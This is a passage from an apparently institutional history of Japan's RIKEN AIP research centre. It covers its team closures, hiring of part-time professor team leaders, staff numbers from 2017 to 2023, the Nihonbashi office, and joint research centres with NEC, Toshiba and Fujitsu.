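| AI Safety and Reliability | Mathematical Intelligence Group |
| Business and Economic Information Fusion Analysis | Mathematical Intelligence Group |
| AI Utilization in Society and Legal System | Closed |
| Science, Technology and Society | Closed |
| Decentralized Big Data | Closed |

The technical and statistical teams stayed, while the teams working on law, culture and people's control over their own data closed. Other teams in these fields had closed earlier, including Information Law in 2020 and AI Ethics and Society in 2022. Sugiyama gave reasons for creating the new groups but not for closing this group.

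The centre still does the engineering half of MEXT's 2016 proposal, working on privacy, fairness and security, but no remaining team has law or ethics as its main subject. The closest may be the Explainable AI Team in the Physical Intelligence Group, which draws on the humanities and sciences to study how AI systems reach their conclusions and how to explain those conclusions in terms people find convincing.

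## Hiring the first researchers and opening the Nihonbashi office

In May 2016 RIKEN AIP had research plans but almost no staff. Less than a year and a half later it had 297 people. It grew this fast mainly by hiring professors who kept their university posts, although the reviewers had asked for full-time staff.

### The hiring plan

MEXT wanted the centre to be more than an "All Japan" project that brought together the country's best people. On 27 May 2016 it told CSTI's panel that Western universities and companies were international centres where foreigners gathered. It said Japan should build such a centre too, instead of hiring a few *suketto gaikokujin* ("foreign helpers", a phrase best known from baseball clubs that sign foreign players). At least 30% of the researchers were to be foreign.

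MEXT also promised long-term posts and internationally competitive pay. It planned more support for master's and doctoral students, because far fewer students go on to a doctorate in Japan than in the West. RIKEN would publish an open call for applications in early June, but Sugiyama and the centre's office were already approaching well-known researchers, especially abroad.

In December 2015, CSTI praised the 30% target and the plans for adequate salaries and long-term employment, but asked how the centre would find good researchers who would make it their main job. It wanted the centre to hire people in their twenties and thirties, because the project aimed at results 10 to 15 years away.

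The promise about pay depended on a new law. Until then, national research institutes had to take civil servants' salaries into account when they set their own. On 11 May 2016 parliament passed a law that gave special status to RIKEN, AIST and the National Institute for Materials Science. From 1 October these three could base researchers' pay on how their work rated internationally, which allowed much higher salaries.

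The law gave the centre only limited help with hiring. It lifted a limit on pay, but the centre still had to fund higher salaries from its small first budget. AIST gained the same freedom, so the law gave RIKEN no advantage over AIRC when both wanted to hire the same person. Applications to the open call were also due almost four months before the new rules took effect.

The reviewers doubted that money would be enough. Toshiaki Shirai, the panel's chair, presented its findings on 27 July and argued that good researchers attract others, according to the minutes. He had also heard that the centre was struggling to recruit full-time researchers. In September CSTI asked for more full-time researchers, on long-term contracts and free to work only on the centre's research. It expected top researchers to achieve more by working together.

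### Professors with two jobs

The centre worked around the shortage by inviting professors and associate professors with international reputations to lead teams part-time, according to RIKEN's centenary history. They kept their university posts. Students could join as part-time research assistants and learn on the job. The centre employed 215 of them in FY2018, according to the 2020 evaluation by MEXT's advisers.

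RIKEN filled the top post first. Sugiyama took office on 1 July 2016, a date he gave CSTI's evaluation committee later that month, and the centre was opening teams by September. It is harder to say when individual team leaders started, because RIKEN AIP's July 2025 brochure lists them without start dates.

Koji Tsuda, for example, was a professor in the same University of Tokyo graduate school as Sugiyama, and his team at the centre used AI to design molecules and materials. The centre also recruited people from much further away, such as Kentaro Inui, a language researcher at Tohoku University in northern Japan.

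As a side effect, independent review became harder. When MEXT's Information Committee evaluated the centre in 2020, six of its 22 members, including Tsuda, Inui and the centre's deputy director, Naonori Ueda, had to stay out of the discussion because they had an interest in the result.

The centre could hardly have grown this much in any other way. Its FY2019 budget of 3,051 million yen came to about 3.7 million yen for each person it then counted as staff, which is too little for a full-time researcher, and the budget also had to cover computers and offices. Other professors, like Sugiyama, had little reason to give up a secure university post. If many had done so, the universities would have lost the people who train doctoral students, and Japan already had too few doctoral students.

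### Staff numbers from 2017 to 2023

The table combines figures from the centenary history, Sugiyama's slides of October 2019, the 2020 evaluation and Sugiyama's slides for a January 2024 meeting of the Information Committee. Each source counts staff differently, so the rows do not form a single series.

| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | 297 people in 44 teams and 7 units |
| October 2019 | 824 people, of whom 186 full-time and 638 part-time |
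| January 2020 | 53 heads of research teams and 110 full-time researchers, among others |
| December 2023 | 137 full-time researchers, 284 visiting researchers and 96 students |

The figure of 297 is slightly above the 280 or so people MEXT had planned for, but it is a headcount that includes student part-timers as well as researchers. Two years later, more than three-quarters of the staff were part-time.

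Most team leaders also had their main job elsewhere. The 2020 evaluation mentions 34 part-time heads, presumably among the 53, since the centre had only 52 teams in 2019. If so, they led nearly two-thirds of the teams.

MEXT's advisers considered the part-time heads a strength. They gave the centre a network of smaller bases at universities across the country, and the advisers thought the centre had made a name for itself on a limited budget. In 2022, MEXT told CSTI that the 34 part-time heads were part of what it had done to secure good researchers, although CSTI had asked for nearly the opposite in 2016.

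In October 2019 Sugiyama listed the difficulty of communicating closely with researchers in so many places among the centre's weaknesses. By December 2023 the centre had bases at nine places besides its Tokyo office, from Tohoku University in the north to Kyushu University in the south. It made the legal experts it needed visiting researchers because they were mostly experienced law professors and practising lawyers, whom RIKEN found extremely difficult to employ as full-time researchers.

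The centre later moved somewhat closer to what CSTI had wanted. Between 2019 and 2023 it cut the number of teams from 52 to 36, while the number of full-time researchers rose from 110 in January 2020 to 137. If both counts use the same definition, the average team grew from about two full-time researchers to almost four.

### Which promises the centre kept

The centre met its target for foreign researchers. In December 2023, about 55 of its full-time researchers, or 40%, were foreign. Sugiyama's slides do not give the share for the much larger group of visiting researchers and students.

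Team leaders at the centre held their meetings in English, the office translated its notices, and staff could take Japanese lessons outside working hours. The centre also signed agreements with universities abroad and took in their students as interns. The number of interns rose from 2 in FY2016 to 61 in FY2019, then fell to 1 in FY2020 because of the pandemic.

Recruitment remained hard. In 2019 Sugiyama reported that very few doctoral students and researchers in Japan worked on machine learning theory, and that companies and universities in Japan and abroad competed for them. He could attract foreign researchers but struggled to recruit the very best consistently. Even housing was an obstacle for foreign team leaders.

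The centre did worse on pay and long-term posts. In May 2023 its advisory council, nine experts chaired by Klaus-Robert Müller of the Technical University of Berlin, found that excellent researchers had no clear path to a permanent position. The council recommended more competitive salaries, a promotion and tenure system, and help with childcare and housing. It also urged RIKEN to give the centre a permanent budget quickly, and warned that it would otherwise lose talented people.

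This problem went back to the founding. MEXT had promised long-term posts in a programme with a fixed end, and a researcher hired in 2020 could see that funding was due to end in six years. By the end of 2023 about 160 people had left for jobs elsewhere, many as professors or associate professors. Sugiyama presented this as a success, which it was for a centre that aimed to train researchers, but some may also have left because they could not stay beyond the end of the programme.

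### The Nihonbashi office

The centre's main office is on the 15th floor of the Nihonbashi 1-chome Mitsui Building, in a business district of central Tokyo. According to RIKEN's *Access to Center for Advanced Intelligence Project*, the building connects directly to Nihombashi underground station and is six minutes' walk from Tokyo station. Haneda airport is about half an hour away by train. Sugiyama listed the location among the centre's strengths in 2019. It suited professors who came in from other cities and was more convenient for most visitors than RIKEN's headquarters in Wako, outside Tokyo.

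The office probably opened in January 2017. The 2020 evaluation gives that month for the opening of the centre itself, which cannot be right because the centre already had several teams by then, but the date makes sense for the office. RIKEN AIP says it began full operation in FY2017, "with the opening of a new office in Nihonbashi", and Sugiyama's 2017 column gives the same year. FY2017 began in April, so the staff apparently moved in during the last months of FY2016 and the centre started full operation soon afterwards.

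It is unclear where the first staff worked before the Nihonbashi office opened. The part-time team leaders had their university laboratories, so the lack of an office would have mattered less to them than to full-time researchers and administrators.

The office has an open discussion space, to which RIKEN AIP invites researchers and engineers from related fields. This fitted the plan to work with companies and other institutes. RIKEN asks visitors to arrange their visit with a member of staff beforehand, and they pass through a security gate on the way to the fifteenth-floor office.

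### The proposal for a shared site

CSTI had instead wanted the new centre and AIRC to share a site so that they could operate as one, and had included this in its urgent demands of December 2015. At the evaluation committee's meeting on 5 April 2016, a member asked about the prospects for a shared site and whether MEXT still held to the idea. In September CSTI repeated the request and extended it to all three ministries' centres, because it thought that researchers in the same place would exchange more ideas.

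The shared site that CSTI had requested was never set up. The Nihonbashi office opened about four months after CSTI's second request, so RIKEN's plans may already have been well advanced. AIST has its own AI research base at Tokyo Waterfront, which it enlarged in 2018 with a new research building. RIKEN later shared the Nihonbashi address, but only with its own units. RIKEN's *Access to Tokyo Liaison Office* lists a liaison office, a centre for theoretical and mathematical sciences and the Tokyo office of its computational science centre.

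MEXT does not seem to have publicly explained why the plan failed. In its 2022 report to CSTI, it described cooperation among the three institutes without mentioning a common site. The institutes had instead set up an "AI R&D Network", which links AI research organisations across Japan. CSTI's follow-up review in FY2017 should have covered the question, but it is unclear whether that review took place.

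The most likely explanation is that neither institute had much reason to move. They reported to different ministries, had separate budgets and did different kinds of work. In 2019 Sugiyama proposed other ways to cooperate that didn't require a shared building, such as putting all three institutes' software on a supercomputer that AIST ran for AI research, and holding joint workshops at universities abroad.

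CSTI's idea of a common site was still reasonable, since people cooperate more easily when they meet every day. But the benefit would have been limited, because most of RIKEN AIP's team leaders had their main jobs at universities, and a common site would have brought only part of the centre closer to AIRC. Those in Tokyo were already in the same city as AIRC.

### The company collaboration centres

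RIKEN also announced joint research centres with NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu on 10 March 2017, to help meet CSTI's demand for early work with industry. The centres opened on 1 April as part of RIKEN AIP. RIKEN already had a general scheme for such centres, in which a company brings a problem and its own researchers, and RIKEN adds scientists who work on related questions.

Each company chose a different theme:

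- NEC wanted accurate learning from small amounts of data, which was close to the centre's own speciality.
- Toshiba wanted AI that learns by itself how to make factories and infrastructure more productive.
- Fujitsu wanted AI that helps people make decisions when conditions change in ways nobody expected.

Fujitsu published the most detailed plan. For the first three years, its researchers and RIKEN's team leaders would work on three projects. The first was machine learning that makes good predictions from scarce or incomplete data and can show cause and effect. The second would use computer simulations to produce training data for situations that are hard to observe. The third would turn large amounts of unorganised information into knowledge that AI could use to plan policies. The two groups would combine the results in the last two years, up to March 2022.

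This plan involved companies in the research from the start, as CSTI had asked, but allowed five years for the work, longer than CSTI had wanted to wait for first results.

The centre had four such partnerships by 2020, as well as ordinary research contracts with many other firms. In FY2018 it took in 147 engineers and researchers from 40 companies, who worked on their employers' problems alongside the centre's own staff. The number of companies doing joint research fell from 39 in 2018 to 25 in 2022, while the number of technical advice arrangements rose from none to 15, so the total stayed about the same. Sugiyama explained that the centre had begun to reclassify some joint research as advice in FY2021, because that described the work better.

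The work with Fujitsu on ultrasound scans of unborn babies' hearts shows how long research could take to become a product. In July 2019 the partners announced a method that automatically finds shadows in the images, which can hide parts of the heart. It learned from scans that no doctor had labelled. That October, Sugiyama expected the screening technology to be in a Fujitsu product by FY2020. Fujitsu released it in 2025, three years after the collaboration centre was due to end.
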